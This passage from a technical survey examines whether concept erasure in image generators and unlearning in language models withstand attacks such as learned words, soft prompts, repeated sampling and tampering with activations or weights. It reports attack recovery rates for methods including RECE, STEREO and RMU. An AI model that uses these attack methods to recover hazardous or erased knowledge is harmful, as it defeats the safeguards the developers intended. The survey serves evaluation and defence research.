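The invented numbers from the UCE example illustrate the effect of the extra rounds. The name was $(1,0)$, and the embedding that revived the concept was $(5,-0.5)$. After that embedding is erased with the same replacement and $\lambda$, the next reviving embedding is about $(678,-85)$. A text encoder that outputs vectors of limited length could hardly produce it, but someone who supplies conditioning embeddings directly can, up to rounding errors.

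In practice RECE doesn't use the exact $c'$, because erasing it badly damaged images of unrelated concepts. Gong and colleagues add a penalty, $\lambda'\lVert c'\rVert_2^2$, that keeps the embedding short. They also stop after a few rounds, once the shortened embedding no longer produces the concept. The algebra above implies that this result holds only for the shortened embedding, though they take it to mean that little of the concept is left.

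The RECE paper's robustness comparison used three attacks that search for prompts, and RECE looks strong against them. In Lu and colleagues' tests, UnlearnDiffAtk produced the erased concept in 7.2% of RECE's images, down from 26.8% for UCE. Learned words, which give the attacker far more to adjust, produced it in 58.2%. RECE seems to have widened the blocked region enough to stop the prompt search but not the learned words.

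### Making the images themselves less likely

STEREO and RECE both work from a list of inputs. Gradient ascent and task vectors target the images. Ordinary training changes the weights to reduce the error in the denoiser's noise prediction, and gradient ascent takes pictures of the concept and changes the weights to increase it:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+s\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

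where $s$ is the step size. This error has no upper limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop, and stopping late harms everything else the model draws.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, go about it indirectly. They train a copy of the denoiser to draw the concept more often, using an empty caption for every picture, and subtract the change in weights from the original:

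$$\theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta_0-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_0).$$

Task-vector erasure doesn't use the concept's name, so the edit doesn't target any particular embedding. To test whether this helps, one experiment erased zeros from a small generator of handwritten digits whose "prompt" was a vector of eight numbers. With so few dimensions, it was possible to test a grid across the whole input space, and five values per dimension gave 390,625 prompts. A model trained to draw other digits when asked for a zero still produced zeros with very high probability on some of these prompts. Task-vector erasure kept that probability much lower on every grid tested. This is about as close as anyone has come to checking all embeddings, but a coarse grid in eight dimensions is far from a search in 768.

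On Stable Diffusion, the result depends on the strength $\alpha$. A small value blocked the concept's name but not a learned word, while a larger value blocked both but did some damage to unrelated images. To choose $\alpha$, Pham and colleagues learn 100 different words for the concept, at varying distances from its name, and look for a value that blocks all of them. They learn these words on the unedited model, reasoning that such words often work on edited models too. But in the tests by Weng's group described earlier, words learned on the unedited model worked less than half as often on ESD as words learned on ESD itself, so a strength that blocks all 100 may still be too low to stop an attacker who learns words on the edited model. Leaving some layers out of the subtraction reduced the damage to unrelated images, although the best choice of layers differed between concepts.

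### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues propose two models of how an edit erases a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit steers the model away from the concept for certain inputs, but the model can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, inputs still guide the model toward the concept, but images of it have become unlikely, so the model generates the closest thing it can. Destruction-based removal should resist every kind of attack, but is also expected to do more harm to related concepts.

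Their figures, averaged over ten objects and three styles, give the following rates at which a classifier recognised the concept.

| Edit | Name only | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
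| Task vectors | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The division seems to hold up at first. The bottom three edits resist learned words and leave the model noticeably worse at drawing unrelated concepts than the top four do. General damage to the model doesn't explain their resistance. Gradient ascent's score on unrelated concepts is 70% of UCE's. If it had only made the model worse at everything, learned words should have recovered the erased concept at about 70% of UCE's rate, or in half of the images, but they recovered it in 0.6%.

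STEREO is harder to classify. Its loss, like ESD's, trains the model to steer away from the concept when it receives certain embeddings. This is avoidance by construction, though it covers more embeddings, yet STEREO's row resembles gradient ascent's. The two methods differ on the probes that don't use learned words. When the original model ran the first ten steps, STEREO finished the erased concept far more often than gradient ascent did. So a denoiser can have a low rate under textual inversion and still be able to complete a church that the original model has started.

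Lu and colleagues also strengthened each edit gradually and watched what the model drew in place of the concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures drifted steadily away from the concept and tended to settle on one substitute, while both versions of ESD produced a mixture of pictures, as the two models predict. This is weak evidence on its own because, as they acknowledge, an edit that only avoids a concept can also settle on one substitute. They don't regard the division as absolute, and it is better used to describe how an edit behaves under several probes than to classify methods.

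### Does a robust model have to draw other things worse?

The unedited model produces these 13 concepts recognisably about 78% of the time, so STEREO's 52.8% is a large loss. Srivatsan and colleagues report a small loss for their tench edit, with FID rising from 14.1 to 16.5 and the match between images and captions barely changing. These findings can both be right, because Lu and colleagues asked for particular objects and styles, while FID and caption match are averaged over a broad range of images and can stay almost the same when a model gets worse at, for example, golf balls.

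Some of the loss may be unavoidable. Churches share towers, arches and stained glass with other buildings, so an edit that makes all pictures of churches unlikely will probably affect pictures of those buildings too. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 concepts in *Erasing More Than Intended?* and found that erasing one often suppressed or distorted others, which they call concept entanglement. The problem also affects edits that require no training. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) takes as its starting point that precise erasure often harms related concepts.

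But current methods clearly lose more performance than they have to. In the table, task vectors resist learned words as well as STEREO does and score 7.6 points higher on unrelated concepts. ESD-u has half the recovery rate of ESD-x and scores less than one point lower. STEREO's second stage improved both robustness and image quality, which could not happen if the first stage had already reached a fixed limit.

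More recent defences claim to do better, with mixed support:

- *SuMa* maps the range of embeddings that express a concept onto that of a close neighbour, so a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck. The paper reports attack success rates comparable to STEREO's with better image quality, for narrow concepts like this one.
- Yin and colleagues' method, S-GRACE, trains the text encoder for four minutes. For Van Gogh's style it matched STEREO's 0% under ordinary prompts and three prompt attacks, with an FID of 13.9 against STEREO's 16.2. However, Yin and colleagues concede that it remains vulnerable to learned words, which is the attack that STEREO was built to stop.
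- *AEGIS* trains the model's response to the concept's prompt towards an optimised target near the centre of the concept's meaning, where earlier methods used a hand-picked one, and claims gains in both robustness and retention.
- *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) claims a better balance between removal and preservation, but not the greatest robustness. In its comparison, STEREO and another robust edit, DUO, suppressed recovery by learned words more strongly and significantly damaged the concepts they should have preserved.

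*SuMa* therefore makes the best case for a better trade-off between resisting learned embeddings and preserving image quality, but its claim covers only narrow concepts. Any such claim needs both robustness and image quality measured on the same model, because a model can resist attacks simply by being unable to draw anything coherent. When Yin and colleagues switched off either of the two terms that protect S-GRACE's other images, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to zero, but FID rose to around 90.

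A model trained without the concept would show how much of the loss is unavoidable. If that model also drew cathedrals badly, then an edited model's bad cathedrals would be an unavoidable result of removing the concept of churches. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Srivatsan and colleagues trained such a model, so we can only guess how much of the 25-point loss is avoidable.

### One attack in training, another in testing

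Adversarial training lowers the success of the embeddings found by the attacker used in training, and may do the same for similar embeddings. The capability $C(M,A)$ defined earlier also covers attacks that start elsewhere, run longer or minimise a different loss. STEREO used two learned words per concept, and its method does not rule out a third, very different word that could still produce the concept.

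Training against a weak attacker makes this worse. To save time, AdvUnlearn estimates its attack loss from one random noise sample per step, and RACE, another robust edit, uses one sample for the whole search. Yin and colleagues compared both shortcuts with a search that used ten samples per step, on partly trained ESD models. Images from the full search scored 27.3 for similarity to Van Gogh's style, and those from RACE's shortcut scored 24.8. AdvUnlearn's shortcut was almost as good as the full search for Van Gogh but fell short for churches. Training on poor imitations of a concept leaves better ones unblocked, which may partly explain why learned words recovered tench from RACE in 92.6% of images in Srivatsan and colleagues' tests.

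The ranking of the edits also depends on the attack. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, RECE (7.2%) does better than task vectors (10.3%), but under textual inversion it does far worse (58.2% against 6.2%). UnlearnDiffAtk recovered more than textual inversion did from both task vectors and gradient ascent, so the embedding search is not always the harder test. The two attacks overlap, but neither includes everything the other can do. UnlearnDiffAtk can change several tokens and keeps the concept's name in the prompt, while textual inversion usually replaces the name with one free vector.

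RECE's failure is also odd because it trains against conditioning embeddings, which bypass the text encoder, yet it fails against learned words, which have to pass through the encoder and so give an attacker less access. Training against the stronger form of access didn't protect the model because RECE tried only one short embedding per round.

Later evaluations are broader. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) tests its edit with learned words, two prompt attacks, paraphrases and prompts for neighbouring concepts. All of these inputs pass through the text encoder, so good results on them would not show whether the edit holds when the attacker supplies conditioning embeddings or a half-finished image.

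## Soft prompts on unlearned language models

Testers can also audit language models by appending a soft prompt, made of learned vectors, to the word embeddings of a question. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, believed they were the first to test unlearning this way. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still lists such attacks among the robustness tests for unlearned models. Schwinn and colleagues' version differs from others in that the search for the soft prompt never uses the answer.

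### Searching for an opening instead of an answer

Suppose that the question $x_i$ is "What is the name of the village near Hogwarts?" The tester writes the opening of a confident reply, such as "Indeed, the village is named", and stops before the name. The search looks for a soft prompt $v$ that makes this opening likely. If the opening $y_i$ has $m$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i(v)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P\left(y_{i,j}\mid \text{embed}(x_i)\oplus v,\;y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,j-1}\right).$$

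At each step the program computes the gradient of this loss and updates the soft prompt by

$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_v\mathcal{L}_i(v)\right).$$

Every number in $v$ thus moves up or down by the same amount, $\alpha$, however steep the slope is. Schwinn and colleagues tried five ways of updating the vectors and found this one the most stable. The model's weights stay fixed, and the vectors can move any distance from those of real words.

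An individual attack learns a new soft prompt for each question. A universal attack learns a single one for all $N$ questions by minimising the average loss:

$$\min_v\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_i(v).$$

Schwinn and colleagues also read the model's intermediate layers. Normally only the last layer's output becomes a token, but their program converts each earlier layer's output into its most likely token too, which produces one text per layer. Only the last layer's token goes back into the model as input for the next step. This method may reveal a fact that appears partway through the network but that later layers suppress.

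The choice of target matters more than any of these details. Textual inversion needs pictures of the erased concept, and Chen and colleagues optimised their soft prompts to produce the answers themselves. Their method worked equally well on models that had never seen the facts. A target such as the opening "Indeed, the village is named" contains no answer for the search to copy into the vectors. It implies that the question has an answer and puts the model at a point where a name should come next, but the name itself has to come from the model or from a lucky guess.

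### The Harry Potter test

Schwinn and colleagues first audited a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. For the audit, they had GPT-4 write 55 questions with short answers, and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right keyword. The original Llama 2 answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%), and the unlearned model answered two (3.6%). The table shows what soft prompts of different lengths recovered from the unlearned model.

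| Attack | Layers read | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Last only | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Individual | All | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| Universal | Last only | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| Universal | All | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

The best result, 30.9%, is 17 correct answers, only two fewer than the original model gave. Reading all the layers added three to five correct answers in each case. The last layer still gave the most correct answers of any single layer, and the first 16 layers gave none.

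Longer soft prompts and soft prompts fitted to a single question both did worse. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the vectors are fitted so closely to producing the opening that what follows it gets worse. The pattern also counts against the idea that the vectors were supplying the answers, since 20 vectors fitted to one question could encode far more of an answer than one vector shared by 55 questions. However, the differences amount to only a few questions.

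Much better evidence comes from a universal attack trained on a quarter of the questions and tested on the rest. The best version recovered the answers to 12 of the 42 new questions (28.6%). Because the attack's single vector was fitted to other questions and its training targets contained no answers, it can't plausibly contain the names of Harry's godfather and the village near his school. At most, it can carry the topic and a tendency to answer directly. In this respect, the test is more convincing than the recovery of French horns or churches with a word learned from photographs of them.

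Some of the replies may still be guesses. Without a soft prompt, the unlearned model answered the question about Harry's godfather by describing a character in a novel by Robert Galbraith (a pen name of J. K. Rowling's). With a soft prompt, it answered Sirius Black, which is hard to guess. But it also gave the three-headed dog's name as Fluffy, after several false starts in the same reply, and it could have guessed that because Fluffy is a common name for a pet. A keyword test gives full credit for both answers. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether pushing the model towards confident openings leads it to make things up more often.

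They generated 100 tokens following the question, the soft prompt and the opening. This description suggests that the program inserted the opening itself each time. If so, some of the answers may be due to the opening rather than the soft prompt. They don't report a run with the opening but no soft prompt, which would settle this.

### One try against thousands

The comparison between 30.9% and 34.5% strongly favors the attack, because the original model had only one try at each question. Schwinn and colleagues collected the unlearned model's output after each of the attack's 100 search steps and counted a question as answered if any output contained the keyword. Llama 2 has 32 layers at this size, so reading all of them at each step gives up to 3,200 texts per question.

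Counting this way makes sense when the concern is a leak, because a model that has unlearned someone's address still fails if it reveals the address on the 90th attempt. But measuring how much of the original model's knowledge survived requires giving the original model the same number of attempts, and Schwinn and colleagues don't report its score under that condition.

One experiment tested repeated sampling without any learned vectors. The unlearned model generated 100 replies to each question, picking each token at random from the ten most likely. It gave a correct answer to 27.8% of the questions at the best of five temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice is) and to 7.3% at the lowest temperature.

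With about 100 replies per question and only the last layer read, sampling reached 27.8%, slightly more than the best soft prompt's 25.5%. The higher figure of 30.9% required reading the intermediate layers. Combining soft prompts with sampling raised the total to 38.2%, above the original model's score from a single try. An unlearned model can hardly contain more information about Harry Potter than the model it came from, so the extra tries must account for at least part of that result.

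Soft prompts had a higher success rate per reply than sampling, 9.7% against 3.6%, although the 9.7% covers only attacks that triggered the opening. If each sampled reply had an independent 3.6% chance of being right, 100 replies per question would include a right answer to about 97% of the questions. The actual figure was 27.8%, so the model must have given the right answer fairly often to a few questions and almost never to the others.

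Two of the same researchers returned to this model in a later paper, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024). The team sampled many replies to each question and calculated an upper limit on the chance that the next reply would leak the answer. This limit was above 10% for 38% of the Harry Potter questions. The limit depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. If no replies leaked the answer, a 95% limit would be about 14% with 20 replies and 0.3% with 1,024, the number the team used on another benchmark. With 1,024 replies, a limit above 10% would therefore mean real leakage.

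### Invented authors and a model that never saw them

A baseline model that was never trained on Harry Potter is hard to find, because almost any web training set includes text about him. TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, avoids this problem. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the authors' profiles and then had it unlearn 1% of them, using either gradient ascent or gradient difference. Both methods raise the model's error on the material to forget, and gradient difference also keeps the error low on everything else.

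The replies were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. Replies to ordinary prompts scored 0.28 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 0.26 after unlearning with gradient difference. Soft prompts raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54, and using 20 vectors instead of one made hardly any difference. The training target for these soft prompts was always "Sure, the answer is". Universal soft prompts trained on a quarter of the questions scored up to 0.52 on the rest.

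The transfer is again impressive, but ROUGE is a poor measure of recovered facts. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that TOFU's reference answers are full sentences in which only a few words are the secret. In one example, the question gives an author's place and date of birth and asks for the name. The reference answer is a 13-word sentence that repeats those details and ends with the name, Moshe Ben-David. A model not trained on this author gave the wrong name, Amos Golan, but its answer still contained 10 of the 13 words because the rest of it repeated the question. A soft prompt could therefore raise ROUGE from 0.27 to 0.5 just by getting a damaged model to write fluent sentences on the topic, without recovering any facts. Schwinn and colleagues don't report scores for the original model or for one trained without these authors, so their TOFU result is weak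 evidence of how much information remained after unlearning.

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a fairer test, though with sampling and not soft prompts. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ replies:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\right].$$

For TOFU, a second model checks whether each reply implies the correct answer, and $S_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. Leak@k is the expected share of questions with at least one leak in $k$ tries. The table gives their results for a small Llama 3.2 model, including a baseline trained without data on the authors to be forgotten. NPO (negative preference optimisation) treats the answers to be forgotten as rejected replies and makes them less likely, and BLUR-NPO is a later variant.

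| Model | 1 try | 4 tries | 32 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 52.7% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on these authors | 16.9% | 30.8% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 38.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 23.8% | 43.7% | 55.2% |

The never-trained model "leaked" the answers to 62.2% of the questions within 128 tries. It can't have remembered them, so these must be lucky guesses or generous judgements. It scored 30.8% with four tries, while the original model scored 28.8% with one. Anyone who compared those two figures, as Schwinn and colleagues compared 30.9% with 34.5%, would wrongly conclude that the never-trained model had kept all of the original's knowledge.

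At 128 tries, the unlearning method NPO is about halfway between the never-trained and original models, and gradient difference is much closer to the original. BLUR-NPO is below the never-trained model throughout, so it meets the earlier definition of removal for this attack, but this result doesn't show whether it resists soft prompts.

A score can also be suspiciously low. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, samples replies during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the material to forget. The resulting model leaked on only 4.1% of questions in 128 tries, far fewer than the never-trained model. A model that lacks the knowledge should still sometimes produce a right answer by chance, so RULE may be steering the model away from correct answers, which is suppression, or making its replies less varied.

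*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) used eight sets of adversarial text prompts to attack models that had unlearned the same 1% of TOFU. The average success rates were only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points below the original model's 87.5%. An attacker may therefore not need embedding access, but without a comparison to a model never trained on that data, it is unclear how much of this success is guesswork.

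*Nullify* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that changes activations during use, does report results for the original, retrained and unlearned models under the same attacks. Averaged over six kinds of text attack, the answer appeared in 39.1% of the original model's replies and in 9.5% of the replies from each of the other two, but those two differed widely on individual attacks. Prefix injection is the closest of the six to Schwinn and colleagues' openings because it tries to make the reply begin in a set way. Under it, the unlearned model leaked the answer 22.2% of the time and the retrained model 8.7%. On fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts, the unlearned model leaked less often than the retrained one, at 3.0% compared with 21.0%.

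### Representation misdirection

The methods above mostly lower the probability of particular answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the activations inside the model, and developers have used it mainly on hazardous knowledge. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss, which in simpler notation is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}})-a\,u\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{keep}})-h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{keep}})\rVert^2.$$

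Here $h$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $a$ sets the target's length, and $\beta$ weights the second term. Text on the unwanted topic produces activations close to noise at that layer, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. HiRM applies the same idea to the text encoder of an image generator.

RMU has a similar weakness. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied it to Llama 3 by training only layers 5 to 7, which left the later layers unchanged. If a tester replaced the edited model's activations just after layer 7 with the original model's, for every token, the edited model would give the original's answers. This is weaker evidence than the equivalent argument about image generators, because the copied activations may already carry some of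 the facts, whereas a text encoder's output contains no picture. A soft prompt can't bypass the edited layers in this way because it enters the model before them.

Text attacks have had limited success against RMU. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that an RMU model scored 27.7% on a multiple-choice biology test that stands in for hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. Rewording or translating the questions left its score between 25.3% and 28.3%. The knowledge may be gone, but attacks could also fail for another reason. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found that RMU misleads attackers who use gradients to choose their words, so they replace the wrong tokens. A search for a soft prompt also follows gradients, so its failure would be similarly hard to interpret.

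Che and colleagues included a soft-prompt attack in a comparison of eight unlearning methods. They used 64 questions to learn one set of changes to the word embeddings of a fixed introductory line, and limited how large the changes could be. Across 65 unlearned models, this attack tended to do better on the models that were also more vulnerable to text attacks. RMU's score rose from 26% to 34% under the best text attack and to 57% under the best attack on activations or weights. The original model scored 70% without an attack. The attacks on activations or weights included fine-tuning, which was generally the strongest attack, so the 57% does not measure what soft prompts alone can do.

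They argue that a universal attack must draw out knowledge already in the model, since it has to work on questions it was not trained on. This is the same inference as in the Harry Potter test, but it is weaker here because their training targets were correct choices in a multiple-choice test, and a vector can learn how to take such a test. Similarly, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that text prompts that attackers had optimised on fewer than ten samples, which brought a score on this test to nearly 55%, may have introduced information as well as reactivating it.

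In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide something close to a baseline of models never trained on the hazardous topic. They filtered out documents on the topic, trained models from scratch, then attacked them with universal vectors at the input and at several deeper layers. The attacks were surprisingly effective when the model could see all four answer choices, but did not work when it had to judge each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the vectors taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the full test. So if a universal soft prompt raises an unlearned model's score, that is not enough to show that the knowledge survived, at least in this format. The Harry Potter questions are less open to this objection because the model had to produce the names itself.

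Repeated sampling has the same problem with multiple choice. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that RMU's leakage rose with the number of samples, but a model guessing at random among four options will choose the right one at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. They saw a similar rise when a judge scored free-text replies. This is better evidence, though they had no retrained model to compare with on this benchmark.

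Decoding the intermediate layers helped on the Harry Potter model but seems to fail against methods related to RMU. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous material through several forms of representation misdirection. Decoding their intermediate layers did not recover the material, but changing the weights often restored scores to near the original level. Decoding assumes that the activations still have their usual meaning, which representation misdirection alters.

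Some developers have tried to make RMU withstand attacks on the model's activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) adds a perturbation meant to bring the unwanted text back, and trains the model to misdirect the activations anyway. In Che and colleagues' comparison, this version went from 32% without an attack to 39% under the best text attack and 64% under the best attack on activations or weights. Plain RMU rose by almost the same amounts.

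## Telling recovered knowledge from knowledge the attack supplies

When an attack raises an unlearned model's score, some of the right answers may have come from the attack rather than the model. The strongest evidence for this is the soft-prompt experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the same attack worked about equally well on models that had learned a set of invented facts, models that had unlearned them and models that had never seen them.

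### Equal effort for known, unlearned and unseen facts

The facts come from TOFU, with a tenth of its invented authors marked for unlearning. For each question, the program appends a vector that starts as a random token's embedding. It then adjusts the vector for up to 3,000 steps to make the full correct answer likely. If the search fails, the program doubles the number of vectors, up to 16. The score is the number of vectors needed, averaged over all questions and five runs.

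| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by training to refuse | 3.40 | 3.33 |

Three other edits fall within the same range. If the number of vectors needed measured knowledge, the trained models should need the fewest and the never-trained ones the most. Llama 2's figures show a slight trend in that direction, but Llama 3's show a slight trend in the opposite direction.

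No pair of models differed significantly (the lowest p-value was 0.509), but that doesn't establish that the models are equal. That p-value and the published standard deviations imply only about 46 measurements per model, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly two vectors. A larger sample might show differences between some of the edits, but it would do little to make the audit useful, because knowing the facts changes the count by only about a tenth of a vector, and in opposite directions for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

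The count also depends on how long the search runs. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

The same attack on the Llama 2 that had unlearned Harry Potter needed between 4.12 and 6.50 vectors, depending on how the prompt was formatted. An ordinary Llama 3 needed 5.61. Formatting therefore mattered far more than training on the TOFU facts. This part of the study has no score for the original Llama 2, because that model had written some of the test material. In the chat format, hand-written paraphrases were enough to make the unlearned model reveal what it was supposed to have forgotten, without the attack. Chen and colleagues consider it a poor benchmark despite its popularity.

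Their last experiment left out the question and searched for vectors that would make the model produce random strings of printable characters. Such a string is almost certainly not in the training data, and its earlier characters don't help predict the later ones, so the vectors have to supply it. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced over 400. The search often stalled and had to be restarted, though never more than ten times for one string. Computing time set the limit of 400, so longer strings may be possible.

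### How much fits into one vector

Some arithmetic, which Chen and colleagues don't do, explains why this is possible. They drew from 94 characters, so each one carries $\log_2 94\approx6.55$ bits. The models they used take vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a number is commonly stored in 16 bits:

$$150\times\log_2 94\approx 983\ \text{bits},\qquad 4{,}096\times 16=65{,}536\ \text{bits}.$$

The random string takes up 1.5% of the vector. Most facts a developer might want to remove are much smaller. Picking one birth year out of 100 takes 6.6 bits, and picking one name out of a million takes 20 bits.

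The 65,536 bits are only an upper limit, because a frozen model may be unable to read most of what a vector could store. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can read. They placed one learned vector in front of a text and adjusted it until the model predicted the text almost perfectly. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens from books and 792 tokens of random words. They also calculated the information gain,

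$$C_H=H_{\text{LM}}-H_{\text{LM+vector}},$$

where $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the text in bits, first without the vector and then with it. The gain was about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words, or roughly 7% of the upper limit. Books allow twice as many tokens for a similar number of bits because the model can predict much of ordinary prose unaided, and the vector has to supply only the rest.

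These measurements allow up to 1% errors and give the model the correct preceding text at every position. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) found that accuracy fell to 40% when Llama 3.1 generated the 1,568 tokens by itself, since a mistake in the first two tokens usually ruined everything after it. The capacity is still real, because the paper's own method, which adds one token at a time and requires exact reproduction, fitted an average of 1,438 tokens, or 4,391 bits, into one vector.

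This probably explains why the counts on TOFU are nearly equal. At the rate for books, about three bits per token, a 50-token answer is about 160 bits. The attack has to supply all of them to a model that has never seen the answer and fewer to a model that knows it, but one vector can hold many times either amount. When the search needed more vectors, it had probably got stuck, which would fit with its success at one or two vectors after 10,000 steps.

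But this capacity doesn't show that a vector supplied the answer. If the model still retains the answer, the search may find a vector that only triggers its recall, and the output looks the same either way. To tell the cases apart, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish vectors learned on never-trained models from vectors learned on trained ones. It could fit those examples, but its results on vectors from unlearned models were unclear. One possible reason is that a text has no single recognisable vector. Tarasov and colleagues ran searches for the same text from the same starting point with different learning rates, and the searches ended at equally good vectors that were nearly at right angles to each other.

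Testers might learn more by checking whether the model can use the fact. Vectors that reproduce a text perfectly seem to make the model worse at other tasks. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector in front of the passage it encoded, Llama 3.1's accuracy at choosing the right continuation fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. So if a soft prompt brings out an author's birthplace and the model can then answer new questions that depend on it, the fact was probably already in the model. Failure would be only weak evidence that the fact was missing, because the vector may have disrupted the model's reasoning.

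### Keeping the answer out of the search

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the answer $c$ is part of the loss, so every step of the search can write a little of it into the vector. Suppose instead that the tester aims for an opening $y$ that doesn't contain the answer, as Schwinn and colleagues did with Harry Potter. The vector then depends only on the weights $\theta$, the question $x$ and the opening, apart from random choices in the search, and so does the model's reply. It follows that

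$$I(\text{reply};\,c)\le I(\theta,x,y;\,c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If the question and the opening give nothing away, anything the reply reveals about the answer came from the weights. The random-string result doesn't apply to this kind of attack, since no search can produce a particular random string without having that string in its loss.

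In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues call soft-prompt attacks an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning. In the published abstract, they write more cautiously that such attacks "can be" inadequate "in a strong auditor setting" and need careful use. The narrower claim fits the distinction between recovered and supplied knowledge, since the auditor in their experiments has the complete answer as well as the weights.

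Scoring can supply part of the answer. If a tester generates $N$ replies and counts a success when any of them is right, the tester has used the answer to choose among them, and that choice can supply up to $\log_2 N$ bits. Schwinn and colleagues' most generous count allowed 3,200 texts per question, so the choice could supply up to 11.6 bits, which is enough to pick out a birth year from a century but not a name from a million.

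Testers can also use answers in the search and then score the attack on other questions. Those other questions are essential even when one vector serves the whole set, because one vector can hold many answers. Fifty-five names at 20 bits each, for example, take 1,100 bits, which fits in one vector. Success on the questions used in the search is therefore weak evidence that the model still had the knowledge, however many questions there are.

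*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* proposes minimal information injection, a general rule that a test should not add new information to the unlearned model. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of the stronger attacks. Scoring on held-out questions is more practical, because the attack can then inject any amount of information, provided that none of it helps answer those questions.

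### A digit the generator never saw

It is harder to keep the answer out of an attack on an image generator, because textual inversion starts from pictures of the erased concept. In two small checks, Pham and colleagues found that textual inversion did worse with concepts the generator had rarely or never seen in training. For the first check, they trained two generators from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but left the zeros out for one of them. Textual inversion did worse at producing zeros with that generator. In the second check, it did worse with film characters that are rare in Stable Diffusion's training data.

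They estimated how often each of the four film characters appears in LAION-5B, the image collection they take as Stable Diffusion's training data, by searching it for the images most similar to a picture of the character. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy rarely, and Spider-Man 2099 not at all, because his film came out after the collection was released.

Pham and colleagues present these checks as evidence that their attack reliably shows whether a concept exists in a model. The results point that way, but the paper gives no scores for them, so "worse" could mean 2% or 15%, and there is no baseline for judging a figure like the 18.6% for golf balls under UCE. The film characters also differ in more than their frequency, and Spider-Man 2099's costume may be harder to draw than a blue hedgehog.

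Textual inversion probably supplies some knowledge of the concept, since it was designed to make a generator draw particular objects it had never seen. It does this by combining features the generator already knows. A golf ball is a small white sphere with dimples, and a generator could learn each of those features from other pictures. The attack may therefore supply much more of the knowledge needed to draw a golf ball than of the knowledge needed to draw a French horn.

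The capacity calculation gives a rough idea of how much different image attacks could supply at most, again at 16 bits per number.

| What the tester chooses | Upper limit |
|---|---|
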